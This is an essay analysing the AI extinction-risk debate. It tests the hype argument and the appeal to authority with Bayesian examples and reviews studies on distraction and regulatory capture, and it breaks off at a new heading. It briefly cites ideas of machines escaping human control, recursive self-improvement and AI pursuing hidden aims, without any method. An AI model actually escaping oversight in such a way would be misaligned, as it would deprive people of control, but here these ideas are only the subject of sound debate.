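# Hype and authority in the AI risk debate: how much the speakers' motives and standing prove

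## The two arguments, and how a statement counts as evidence

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It differs from the harms that AI already does or may soon do, such as fraud, plagiarism and lost jobs, though people often argue about them together. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated AI risk for decades. The wider public has heard a lot about it since about 2023, partly because some of the people building the most capable AI systems say their own work could end in disaster. Other people with long careers in the field say the fear has no basis.

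Few listeners can settle the technical question themselves, so much of the public dispute is about what the speakers earn, what they know and whether they mean what they say. Two arguments recur. The hype argument is that AI risk is not real because the people who warn of it benefit from doing so. The appeal to authority is that a claim about the risk is true because an expert or leader makes it.

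Both arguments were common in autumn 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented similar warnings from nine experts. Richard Seymour recounts in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that one Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Replies came quickly, and many were more about Coxon and his former employers than about AI itself.

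### The arguments in standard form

In its familiar version the hype argument reassures:

1. People who warn of AI risk gain from doing so.
2. People who gain from saying something will say it whether or not it is true.
3. Therefore AI risk is not real.

The science writer Philip Ball makes this argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026). The essay's standfirst describes the destruction of humanity by AI as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself." Some replies dispute the motive. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), argues that explanations based on profit do not fit how the companies' leaders have behaved. Even if the critics are right about the motive, it does not follow that the danger is unreal. If the speakers would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, a listener learns nothing about the danger from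 hearing it.

The same argument can warn:

1. People who play down AI risk gain from doing so.
2. People who gain from saying something will say it whether or not it is true.
3. Therefore AI risk is real.

Few people state the argument this baldly. Coxon came close when he wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduced, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he had heard them admit fear. He presented this as a firsthand report. To turn it into the full argument, a reader has to add that the calm public tone is a cover-up and that the cover-up proves the danger.

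The appeal to authority needs a premise that people usually leave unspoken:

1. This person is eminent in AI.
2. This person says that AI risk is real (or that it is not).
3. What eminent people in AI say about AI risk is true.
4. Therefore AI risk is real (or it is not).

The argument from authority is used both to warn and to reassure. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports a warning from Elon Musk, who runs an AI business of his own. He said on a podcast in September 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI were calling their models very dangerous, and "I think we should believe them." The reassuring version appears in the headline of an interview with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). LeCun shares the nickname "godfather of AI" with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,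 who disagree with him, so the argument can support either conclusion depending on which of them is cited.

Both arguments can draw on the same speaker. In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) reports that Ng, a machine-learning researcher, called the warnings science fiction and also a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation; he had told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. A reader who drops the worry because Ng is a distinguished researcher is appealing to authority, while one who drops it because the warnings are public relations is using the hype argument. Neither reader has yet considered a reason to think advanced AI would be safe.

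### Sincere, competent, right

People on every side of this dispute conflate three questions: whether the speaker believes what he says, whether he knows enough for his belief to count as evidence, and whether what he says is true. Almost any combination of answers is possible, and the better critics of the 2026 warnings treat the questions separately.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, is the clearest case. (Cooper is the television presenter who had interviewed Coxon.) Marcus accepts that Coxon is sincere and defends him against false stories about his career. He also accepts that Coxon, who had worked inside the companies for about three years, can testify to what people there think. But he sees little reason to credit AI researchers with expertise outside their technical field, for instance about how wars go, and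 the extinction scenario comes down to an imagined war between humans and machines. Marcus then rejects the claim itself, for a reason that would apply equally if Coxon were a professor of military history. He argues that nobody in that camp has explained, with any sophistication, how a superintelligent machine with a motive would bring about the death of every human being.

Seymour's article in Jacobin is more surprising, given its title. He says he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. He argues against the danger on the grounds that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own, so talk of machines that pursue hidden aims mistakes a regular pattern of output for a cause. Whether or not this argument is good, it is about language models and does not depend on what he says about investment or a sales pitch.

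The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, gives nearly the opposite answers to the questions. He first asks how the speaker profits from any such warning, and he compares AI executives to a fertilizer company that announces its product is a horrible carcinogen and keeps shipping it by the truckload. He clearly doubts that they mean what they say. Yet he grants some possibility that AI could lead to human extinction, though he guesses, with what he calls very limited expertise, that nuclear war is more likely to cause it.

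The questions blur again in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf's (2026) interview with the machine learning pioneer for the newspaper Libération. Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He adds that many of the young people at these companies are not really engineers, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and look important. If he is right about them, their opinions deserve less weight, but we can't infer from this what a superintelligent system would do.

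Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He argues that such warnings help sell AI, whether or not the speakers intend it, because a technology that could wipe out civilization sounds like one that could certainly handle office email. He also says that the risks can be real. So even proof that such warnings help sell AI would leave open whether the speakers believe them, and whether they are right to.

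### Why the source of a claim can still matter

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin. A roofer who says a roof leaks stands to earn money from the repair, but the roof may still leak. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the roof is sound because the roofer has a financial motive, since that motive doesn't determine the condition of the roof.

The roofer's interests can still matter, though. A homeowner who can climb into the attic should go and look, but one who can't has little besides the roofer's word, so it matters a good deal how often this roofer reports leaks in sound roofs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the make and color of the passing cars. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.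 His descriptions may still be correct, but you no longer have that reason to believe them. Goldman makes the same point with a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. It makes a difference whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old.

In both examples, the fact about the speaker changes what the listener is justified in believing, but it doesn't change the facts about the cars or the mathematics. It is legitimate to use a claim's origins in this way. When Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, he gives a possible reason, like the blindfold, to trust their statements less. His point deserves an answer, but it would be a fallacy to infer from it that their claims are false.

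Goldman also distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. He defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, more than the great majority of people have, and can use them to answer new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert. Fame is direct evidence of reputation but only indirect evidence of expertise, which weakens any argument that starts from someone being called a "godfather" of AI.

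### What a warning is worth in numbers

Probability theory offers a way to say how far a statement should move a listener. One begins with the prior odds: how likely the claim is, against its denial, before anyone has spoken. Then comes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would say this if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would say it if the claim were false. The odds form of Bayes' rule multiplies them:

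posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% probability that the danger from AI is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a company head would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. The second figure is set high to allow for hype. The likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, so hearing one raises the listener's odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

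If the same person had not warned, that would also have been evidence. The chance of no warning is 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, a ratio of one third. The odds would become 1 to 27, and belief in the danger would fall to about 3.6%.

The two results, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the listener's original belief of 10%. Before the company head speaks, the listener expects a warning with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, and no warning with probability 0.56. The weighted average is therefore 0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6%, which is 8% + 2%, or 10%. A listener cannot expect to become more worried, on average, by listening, so if a warning would raise his belief, the absence of one must lower it.

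The balance is a problem for the hype argument. People who make that argument want a warning to count against the danger, which requires a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that the speaker is more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear. If we swap the numbers, so that he warns with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, a warning lowers the listener's belief from 10% to about 5%. But then his silence would have to raise it to 25%. This is plausible, since a company that knew its product was deadly might well keep quiet. But it is a particular theory of how companies behave, and "they profit from it" does not establish it. It is inconsistent to treat a company's warnings as marketing if you would also have treated its silence as a sign that there was nothing to warn about.

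Weak evidence is evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1. A warning with a ratio of 1.1 raises the listener's probability from 10% to 10.9%. A refutation has a ratio close to zero, and a ratio of 0.01 would lower the same listener's probability to about 0.1%. Calling a warning weak evidence therefore leaves the listener with roughly the probability he had before he heard it, which must rest on other grounds. If he had good reasons for 10% before the executives spoke, he still has them after dismissing everything they said.

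The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak* that an expert's opinion gives only weak support to a claim when nobody yet knows the answer, and he bases this on how experts perform. In a companion paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgment is evidence at all, given that experts share many of the biases of novices. Other philosophers disagree, and the first paper is itself a reply to a critic. Mizrahi's view looks too strong as a claim about every field, since few people would ignore a structural engineer who told them to leave a building. The worry is more serious for forecasts about a technology that does not yet exist. Either way, a ratio has to come from facts about the particular speaker and question, not from a general verdict on experts.

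### Expertise and honesty as separate inputs

The 0.8 and 0.4 in the example were made up. In practice a listener has to estimate such numbers by judging what the speaker knows and whether he is reporting it honestly. The paper *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* treats these as separate tasks for an ordinary citizen, who must ask whether a scientist has the evidence and the skill to evaluate it, and whether the scientist is disposed to communicate honestly. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton also separates them. His checklist for an appeal to authority, which *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) reproduces, has six questions. Is the person a credible expert? Is the expertise in the right field? What exactly did the person assert? Is the person personally reliable? Do other experts agree? Is there evidence behind the assertion?

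Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, turned a checklist treatment of this kind into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what and each influence has a probability. Expertise affects what the speaker believes: a speaker with high expertise believes the truth, and one with none believes things at random. Trustworthiness then affects what the speaker says: a trustworthy speaker says what he believes, and an untrustworthy one says the opposite.

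A little arithmetic shows how a speaker's knowledge and honesty combine. Suppose his belief about AI risk has a 90% chance of being correct, and he reports it honestly 90% of the time and says the opposite otherwise. If the danger is real, he will warn either because he is right and honest (0.9 × 0.9) or because he is wrong and lying (0.1 × 0.1), for a total probability of 0.82. If the danger is not real, the probability of a warning is 0.18. A warning is therefore about 4.6 times as likely if the danger is real, and it raises a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 34%. If he lies half the time, that ratio falls to exactly 1, however much he knows. It is also 1 if he is completely honest but his beliefs are no better than coin flips. Since sincerity cannot make up for ignorance here, knowing that Coxon or anyone else really means a warning settles little about whether it is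 correct.

Harris and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people reason this way. Participants read dialogues between two characters and rated, from 0 to 100, how convinced one character should be of a claim backed by an expert. Their ratings broadly matched the model's predictions. In a later paper building on this work, *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) report that Harris and colleagues' model accounted for 80 to 90% of the variation in average ratings between conditions. That is impressive, but Harris and colleagues adjusted some of the model's settings to the data, which makes any model look better. The experiments also concern how people weigh experts, so they cannot show how expert or honest a given AI executive is.

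For the hype argument the model has an awkward feature, because its dishonest speaker says the reverse of what he believes. Salespeople do not behave like that. They say what helps the sale, and sometimes it is true. Young and de‐Wit replace the liar with a biased source, one who to some degree says what suits his side regardless of the facts. Imagine a speaker who, when impartial, is right about AI risk 90% of the time, and whose commercial interest favors warning:

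| Chance that he warns regardless of the facts | Likelihood ratio of his warning | Listener's belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

Bias can make a warning worthless as evidence, and to that extent the people who call it hype have a point. But no amount of this sort of bias lowers the listener's estimate below 10%, the figure in the last row.

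Young and de‐Wit tested their model on 145 British participants, who read six short dialogues about government policies in an invented country. In each, a character called James told another, Anne, what a source had said about a policy. The source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and leaned toward the government, leaned against it or was neutral. The participants then judged what Anne should believe. The model accounted for 95% of the variation in average answers across the conditions, without being adjusted to fit the data. People gave more weight to the institute head than to the construction worker, and more to a biased source who spoke against his own side than to one who spoke for it.

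A second study, with 724 participants, tested the reverse inference, from the claim to the speaker. According to the model, the less plausible a listener finds a claim, the more bias he should infer in the person who makes it, and the studies supported this too. The inference is reasonable up to a point, but it also suggests how the hype argument can become circular. A listener who thinks human extinction by AI is a silly idea hears a company head warn of it and concludes that the company head must be selling something. If he then cites the selling as his reason for thinking the idea silly, he has counted his starting opinion twice.

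### When the reasons can replace the speaker

All of this applies when a listener has only the speaker's word, but speakers often give reasons too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and one of the best-known people warning of AI risk, discussed that situation in a post of December 14, 2007, which the forum LessWrong later revisited as *[SEQ RERUN] Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a sensible listener believes the geologist and doubts the teenager. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the material, the geologist's fame should now make very little difference.

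The explanation lies in the order of causes. When a claim is true there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence leads experts to believe it. An expert's opinion is informative because it points back to evidence that the listener has not seen. Once he has seen it, the opinion has nothing further to point to:

P(claim | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the opinion. A homeowner who has felt the wet rafters in the attic does not need to know the roofer's commission or reputation. Screening off works against both of the short arguments, because it makes the speaker's motive and standing irrelevant.

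The equation holds exactly only under conditions that real listeners seldom meet. The listener must be able to judge the argument. Someone who cannot may be impressed by a technical case without learning anything from it, and people are poor judges of whether they have understood. The argument must also include everything that persuaded the expert, and published arguments often leave some of it out. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to have heard of the counterevidence, and that some steps in an argument rest on a feel for the subject that takes thirty years to acquire. He would give slightly more credence to a master of probability theory than to himself, even if they made the identical statement.

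How much the speaker matters therefore varies from one claim to the next, even within a single post on X. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for expecting extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Marcus published a review that attacks it. Someone who reads both has little need to know who is more famous or has sold more copies. But no outsider can check Coxon's statement that senior people at the companies talk fearfully among themselves, so a listener has only his access and his honesty to go on. Marcus, who thinks the forecast of extinction is absurd, accepts that Coxon was in a position to know.

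## What the hype argument claims and what it can show

People who call AI risk hype may be making any of four claims. The first is that AI companies invented the idea that AI could end humanity. The second is that the companies amplify an existing idea because a frightening product sounds powerful and attracts money. The third is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does. The fourth is regulatory capture, in which fear leads to rules that suit the companies spreading it. Critics often conflate these claims, but any one can be true while the others are false.

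### Did the companies invent the idea?

The line above Philip Ball's essay in Prospect called the destruction of humanity a story that the industry had imposed, which comes close to accusing the industry of inventing it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, offers something more like evidence in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril points out that earlier official documents on the risks of AI, such as an American one from 2016 and the European Commission's from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of an open letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. This suggests that the idea reached governments late and with the companies' help, but it doesn't show where the idea came from.

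The idea that machines could escape human control is decades older than today's AI companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly and leave humans far behind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) credits him with introducing the idea of an intelligence explosion.

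By the 2000s, AI risk had a small literature and a small community of people who worried about it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Nick Bostrom on superintelligence from 1998, a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny on reducing the risk of human extinction, and work by Yudkowsky from 2008. Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she went to stay with members of the community in 2009. She found about twenty of them living near one another south of San Francisco, with many more commenting on their blogs. DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, started in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

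Some founders of AI companies heard warnings about AI's dangers before they had a product to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* (If Anyone Builds It), a page on their book's website, that they spoke to Sam Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI and told them the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. The same page quotes Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." The warnings passed from worried researchers to the companies, so the charge that the companies invented them is false.

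Companies that did not invent AI risk could still be amplifying it. Soap manufacturers did not discover germs, but they have sold a lot of soap by talking about them. One reader who commented on Grace's post agreed that the companies obviously hadn't invented AI risk as hype. On whether they now use it that way, the reader wrote, "I can't immediately say no!" But germs are real, so the fact that companies use a danger in their advertising does not show that the danger doesn't exist.

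### Do they amplify it?

Critics have made the charge of amplification for at least as long as the public has debated AI risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in Undark, replied that he knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely concerned. But he also saw market forces at work and wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing." He argued that if the public believes AI could end human existence, it will also believe that the people building AI are doing something important, and any business or government without AI will fear being left behind.

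Other critics are blunter. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money." Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI agents generate press and impress investors. Marcus makes the boldest causal claim. He writes that every time someone screams that AI will kill us all, venture capitalists put in billions more. He directs this mainly at people who sincerely want AI development to slow down. In his view, a decade of their warnings has, on balance, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. If he is right, amplification can happen even when every speaker is honest.

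Some of the evidence for the hype argument concerns timing. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported in June that both companies were sharpening their warnings as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, suggested a slowdown in AI development only days after filing confidentially for its listing. The slowdown would depend on competitors around the world agreeing and on someone being able to enforce the agreement. A critic will say that a company can safely propose a pause that it doesn't expect to happen. But both companies were also releasing more capable systems, which would give a worried person a reason to speak up at the same time.

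Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) adds some direct testimony from finance. It explains the attraction for investors: if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves. One person it quotes said that a company wants this kind of attention when courting investors before a listing. Another said that investors were "all over the map." These are opinions about what impresses investors, and nobody in the article measured whether it does.

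The hype argument is weakest in its claim that alarm leads to investment. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They propose a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT impressed people and so drew in investment, and faster development then gave more people cause to worry. On that account, warnings and investment rise together because both follow from the technology, and the pattern that Marcus describes would appear even if no investor had read a warning. To show that the warnings did increase investment, someone would have to compare the investments of people who heard them with those of similar investors who didn't, and none of these critics has done so.

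Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The same section covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies write such sections largely to protect themselves against later complaints from shareholders that they weren't told about a risk. A company with careful lawyers would list extinction whether or not it believed the warning, so the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

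LeCun has no worries at all about extinction, but he doesn't need the hype argument to dismiss the warnings, because he thinks Amodei is wrong about AI. He told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." He thinks it frightens the public and damages the industry. He also called Amodei "deluded," which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

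LeCun had sounded different in the spring. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he advised people not to listen to executives who were predicting mass unemployment, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He can hold both opinions, since an employer may well pay for software that can replace staff, while few customers want software that might kill them. But if his remark about vested interests also applies to warnings about extinction, he has to explain why self-interested executives chose a message so bad for sales.

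Not every company that profits from AI talks up its dangers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Talking up the dangers is still a plausible strategy for some companies and some audiences. It may help a company raise money from people who already believe in AI, but hurt one that is trying to reassure a school district. How much it helps overall is unknown.

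### Does it distract from present harms?

Kayser-Bril's article is also the best statement of distraction as a deliberate strategy. When evidence turned against their products, he writes, most industries of the last century asked for more research, a method they learned from the tobacco companies. AI companies instead direct attention to a possible future catastrophe. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a halt to the training of new language models, but none of them stopped. Politicians were then discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Fear of extinction, he argues, made problems like discrimination and deepfakes look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control what they had built. He adds that von der Leyen praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds after repeating the extinction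 warning, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

This account is plausible and fits the dates, but governments weaken regulations for many reasons, including ordinary lobbying about costs and competition, and Kayser-Bril doesn't try to separate these from the effect of the warnings. He also thinks it unlikely that the executives planned this together. He thinks they probably noticed that their story worked and kept telling it.

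Versions of the distraction argument that don't allege a strategy are also common. In 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. In Calo's version, repairing bias, surveillance, lost jobs and environmental damage would take money and staff, while action against extinction might amount to some vague white papers and workshops. He argues that because money and attention are finite, making one concern a priority leaves less for others.

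Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument so that they could test it piece by piece. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies frame the public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

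A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Much of the hype argument fails to show causation. Executives dominate debates about AI policy, but they also dominate debates in many other industries, usually by playing risks down, and their wealth is enough to explain this. As for framing, companies still respond quickly to present embarrassments. Google's chief executive called the historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. The policy examples also count against the argument. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President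 Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

These are a handful of cases, most of them American and none later than 2024, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction could still occur. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Anyone who finds the hype argument convincing should presumably hold this against the paper, but a better response is to check its evidence, for example by looking up what Newsom signed.

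The best evidence on whether ordinary people are distracted comes from three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran between February and June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. There were 10,800 participants in all, with 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second group read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in quality of writing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within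 ten years and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about extinction did what one would expect to fears of extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If those fears crowded out other worries, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. This is how they changed:

| Rating of immediate harms | When first measured | When repeated in June 2024 |
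|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42 just missed the usual threshold for significance. It was the only hint of distraction in the results, and it did not appear in the larger study that repeated the question. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

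So reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about deepfakes or biased software. The result is much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey participant can rate both extinction and misinformation highly, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. Reading five headlines in a survey is also a much weaker influence than several years of news coverage and private meetings with chief executives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, reaches about the same conclusion. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple theory of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites the opposing argument, by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential policy agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

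If someone did show that legislators neglect present harms because they worry about extinction, that would be a serious complaint about how they use their time. Whether the neglect is a mistake would still depend on how likely extinction is, which can't be estimated from the complaint. Hospital staff can reasonably be angry when a false fire alarm distracts them from their patients, but the distraction isn't evidence that an alarm is false.

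### Does it serve to shape regulation?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its own regulators to serve its interests. Large companies can use safety rules this way because tests, audits and lawyers cost them a small share of their income but may cost a startup all of its income. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic of having a sophisticated capture strategy. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

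The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Amodei also rejected the charge and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. Such denials and endorsements are about as informative as the accusation.

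Critics on the left also see a plan to control regulation, but they think its aim is to keep governments away. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, compares the warnings to a sales technique that Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, named in the 1970s. Amdahl complained that IBM's salespeople spread "fear, uncertainty and doubt" about his company's computers. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now spread fear about their own products, and he gives the example of Anthropic's decision not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. He says the companies want to persuade everyone that only the maker can be trusted to design the technology safely and even to regulate it.

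Sacks thinks the fear brings too much regulation, and Kherroubi Garcia thinks it brings too little. Both could be partly right, since a company might welcome one law and fight another. But if strict and weak laws both count as proof of capture, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count as evidence against capture. To be useful, the hype argument has to predict which rules a company will support. The natural prediction is that a company will support rules that burden its smaller rivals more than itself.

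The California bill that Newsom vetoed provides a rough test of the claim that the AI industry as a whole plans to frighten governments into regulating. The bill applied to the largest models, so it would have fallen mainly on the big companies, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Their opposition is evidence against an industry-wide plan. It is weaker evidence against Sacks's claim, which was about Anthropic, because Anthropic was friendlier to the bill after its sponsors amended it. Still, it would be strange for a company to try to crush startups by supporting a law that mostly binds itself and its largest competitors.

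### What a motive to warn does to the evidence

Even if the critics were completely right about amplification and capture, that would show only that some speakers would warn of AI risk whether or not it was real. The distraction claim would not show even this, because it concerns the effects of a warning rather than the reasons for giving it.

Take the earlier listener, whose belief rose from 10% to about 18% when he heard a company head who would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger was real and 0.4 if it was not. Now suppose that half of all such speakers are pure promoters, who warn whatever the truth, and that the listener can't tell which half he is hearing. The probability of a warning if the danger is real becomes

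0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

and if the danger is not real it becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. The listener's odds rise from 1:9 to 1:7, which takes his probability from 10% to 12.5%. If nine speakers in ten are promoters, the ratio is about 1.04 and his probability rises only to 10.4%. If all of them are, the ratio is exactly 1 and his probability stays at 10%.

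As with the biased speaker in the earlier table, the figure can't go any lower, because each promoter only brings the two probabilities closer together. A motive to warn can therefore leave a warning with no value as evidence of risk, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety.

The hype argument feels stronger than this to a listener who has already taken the warning at face value. Suppose the warning raised his estimate of the risk from 10% to 18%, and he then learns that the speaker would have said the same thing in any case. He should go back to 10%. That looks to him like a reason to worry less, but it only removes what the warning had added. Someone whose whole concern about AI came from listening to chief executives could lose most of it this way, while someone who got it from Good's argument about self-improving machines would lose none.

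The hype argument can get below 10% only if speakers warn more often when there is nothing to fear than when there is. The best support for this is Kayser-Bril's history of how industries have handled danger. Tobacco companies cast doubt on the evidence against smoking, and the nuclear energy industry has always played down the risk of accidents. If companies with dangerous products generally hide the danger, then a company that loudly warns about its product may not have a dangerous one.

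Suppose that half the speakers are promoters as before, and that the rest behave like the tobacco companies, warning with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. The overall probability of a warning is then 0.55 if the danger is real and 0.65 if it is not, a ratio of about 0.85. A warning now lowers the listener's belief in the danger, but only from 10% to 8.6%, even with assumptions chosen to favor the hype argument.

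Nobody has shown that AI companies behave like this. Kayser-Bril's own thesis is that they do the opposite of what tobacco and nuclear companies did, so those industries are a poor guide to how an AI company would act if it knew its product was deadly. A proper test would compare the public statements of AI companies whose systems turned out to be catastrophically dangerous with those of companies whose systems did not, but there are no such cases.

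Anyone who believes that companies go quiet about real dangers should also find Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress more alarming than his signature that year on the one-sentence statement about extinction, though supporters of the theory may not want that conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that in the testimony he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other concerns, and did not mention the threat to human existence that he had written about in 2015.

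## What speakers stand to gain or lose

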